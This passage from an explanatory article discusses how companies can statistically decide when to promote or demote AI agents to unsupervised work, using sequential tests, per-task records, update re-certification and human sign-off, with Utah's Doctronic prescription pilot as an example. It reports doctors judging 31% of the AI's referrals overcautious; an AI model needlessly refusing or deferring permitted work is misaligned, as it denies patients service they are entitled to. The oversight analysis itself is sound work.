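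Keeping the failures in the record reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the company recalculates the 95% upper bound after every task and promotes the agent the first time the bound falls below 1%. An agent that fails 1% of tasks has a 5% chance of promotion at task 299, the first opportunity. Each later check gives it another chance to pass, and by task 1,049 its total chance of promotion is about 13%. With no limit on the number of checks, it would eventually be promoted.

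Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allow for this. The company starts with a score of 1. After each task, it multiplies the score by the probability of the result for an agent that fails 0.1% of the time, divided by the probability for an agent that fails 1% of the time. A success multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The company promotes the agent when the score reaches 20, which takes 332 tasks without a failure. Each failure adds about 255 tasks to that total.

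For the 1% agent, each task multiplies the score by an average of 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because a higher chance would mean coming out ahead on average. The 1% agent's chance of promotion therefore stays at or below 5%, no matter how often or for how long the company checks the score.

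| Rule | 1% agent promoted | 0.1% agent promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, no failures, one attempt | 5% | 74% |
| 473 tasks, at most one failure | 5% | 92% |
| First 300 clean tasks in a row, within 3,000 tasks | 80% | almost 100% |
| Sequential score reaches 20 | at most 5% | 100% eventually |

Under the sequential test, the company can check the results at any time, but the trial is longer, with the 0.1% agent needing about 445 tasks on average. The test also doesn't reliably promote or reject agents with failure rates between 0.1% and 1%. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 50% chance of promotion, compared with 22% under the 300-task rule. The company should therefore replace the 1% in the calculation with the lowest failure rate it wants to keep out.

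### One record or many

An average over different kinds of work can hide a weakness in one of them. In Weber and Taneja's trial, the average after the change of topic looked good at 0.930, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step had dropped to 0.770. Keeping a separate record for each kind of task prevents an agent from earning permission for hard work through good results on easy work.

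Testing each kind of task separately also takes much longer. Under the 300-task rule, ten kinds of task require 3,000 tasks without a failure, and an agent that fails 1% of the time at all ten still has about a 40% chance of wrongly passing at least one. An office that sees a certain request only twice a month would need more than 12 years to collect 300 examples. Companies will have to group tasks, most sensibly by how they can go wrong and how much harm results. Blood thinners belong together because they share the risk of bleeding, even if patients take them for different reasons.

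Using confidence bounds instead of averages matters more when an agent's record is small. One failure in 100 tasks and 10 in 1,000 both average 1%, but the 95% upper bounds are 4.7% and 1.7%. C2 in Weber and Taneja's formula compares the average with the limit, so an agent can pass by luck if the batch is small enough. The drawback of bounds is that good agents stay under supervision while the evidence builds up, and in a case like Utah's, patients wait longer too.

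### Fast demotion and new versions

Taking a permission away should require less evidence than granting it, because demoting a good agent by mistake means some extra hours of approvals for staff, while leaving a bad agent in place may harm customers or patients.

Demotion can be too fast, though. If one failure sends the agent that fails 0.1% of tasks back to the sequential test, it works alone for about 1,000 tasks and then does about 445 under supervision, or 31% of its work. Suppose the company instead checks batches of 100 tasks and demotes the agent after two failures in a batch. That agent would then lose its permission about once in 21,600 tasks, while one whose failure rate had risen to 5% would have a 96% chance of demotion in the first batch. This rule suits mistakes that staff can correct. If a failure could kill someone, waiting for a second one is indefensible, and even immediate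 demotion would not prevent the first death.

Updates raise a different problem, because the old version earned the record. Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate after any change to the model, instructions, tools or working environment. Utah's agreement expects regular updates but has no such rule. Its three phases count patients, and the count doesn't restart when Doctronic changes the AI. Doctors judged 31% of the AI's referrals to them overcautious, and the company's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The tuned version would approve some cases that the earlier one sent to a doctor, so the earlier record of approvals wouldn't cover them. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher quoted by TechTarget, has warned that companies may change a tool significantly after approval without facing the same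 scrutiny again.

If every update erases the record, however, an agent that changes weekly may never earn promotion, and its developer has a reason to put off security fixes. Repeated trials also make it more likely that an unreliable agent will pass by luck. If 20 versions all fail 1% of the time and each gets its own 300-task trial, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes.

Feng and colleagues suggest a faster renewal for minor changes. One way is to give 1,000 old requests to both versions and have people review only the cases where the answers differ, which might be 20 instead of 1,000. This shows what the update changed on familiar work, but not how the new version handles requests unlike the old ones. The company should keep some approvals in place until it has fresh results, and keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back to it.

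### Who may authorize a promotion

Weber and Taneja don't let an agent promote itself, however good its figures, and they record who approved each step. This makes a person answerable for the decision and gives someone the chance to notice what the formula omits. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil take a similar view in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). They rate what an agent can do separately from what it may do, and hold that it should never have more freedom than the organization is prepared to answer for. They let a coding agent act under supervision because people can reverse its changes, but they don't consider commands to a chemical plant reversible.

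A signature approving a promotion means little if the signer gains from it and someone else bears the harm. In Utah, Doctronic's own doctors produced the first agreement figures. The company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state's memorandum proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The agreement itself leaves patients free to sue.

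The state office can change or cancel the pilot, which gives it independence from the company. The medical board can only advise, and its members complained that they learned of the pilot after it had started. The state has since set up a joint working group with them. Involving outsiders takes time, and they usually know less about the system than its developer does. They may also start approving promotions as a formality. But before Doctronic's AI begins sending renewals to pharmacies without a doctor approving them first, the state could at least publish a pass mark, have independent doctors check the sample, and give the board a vote.
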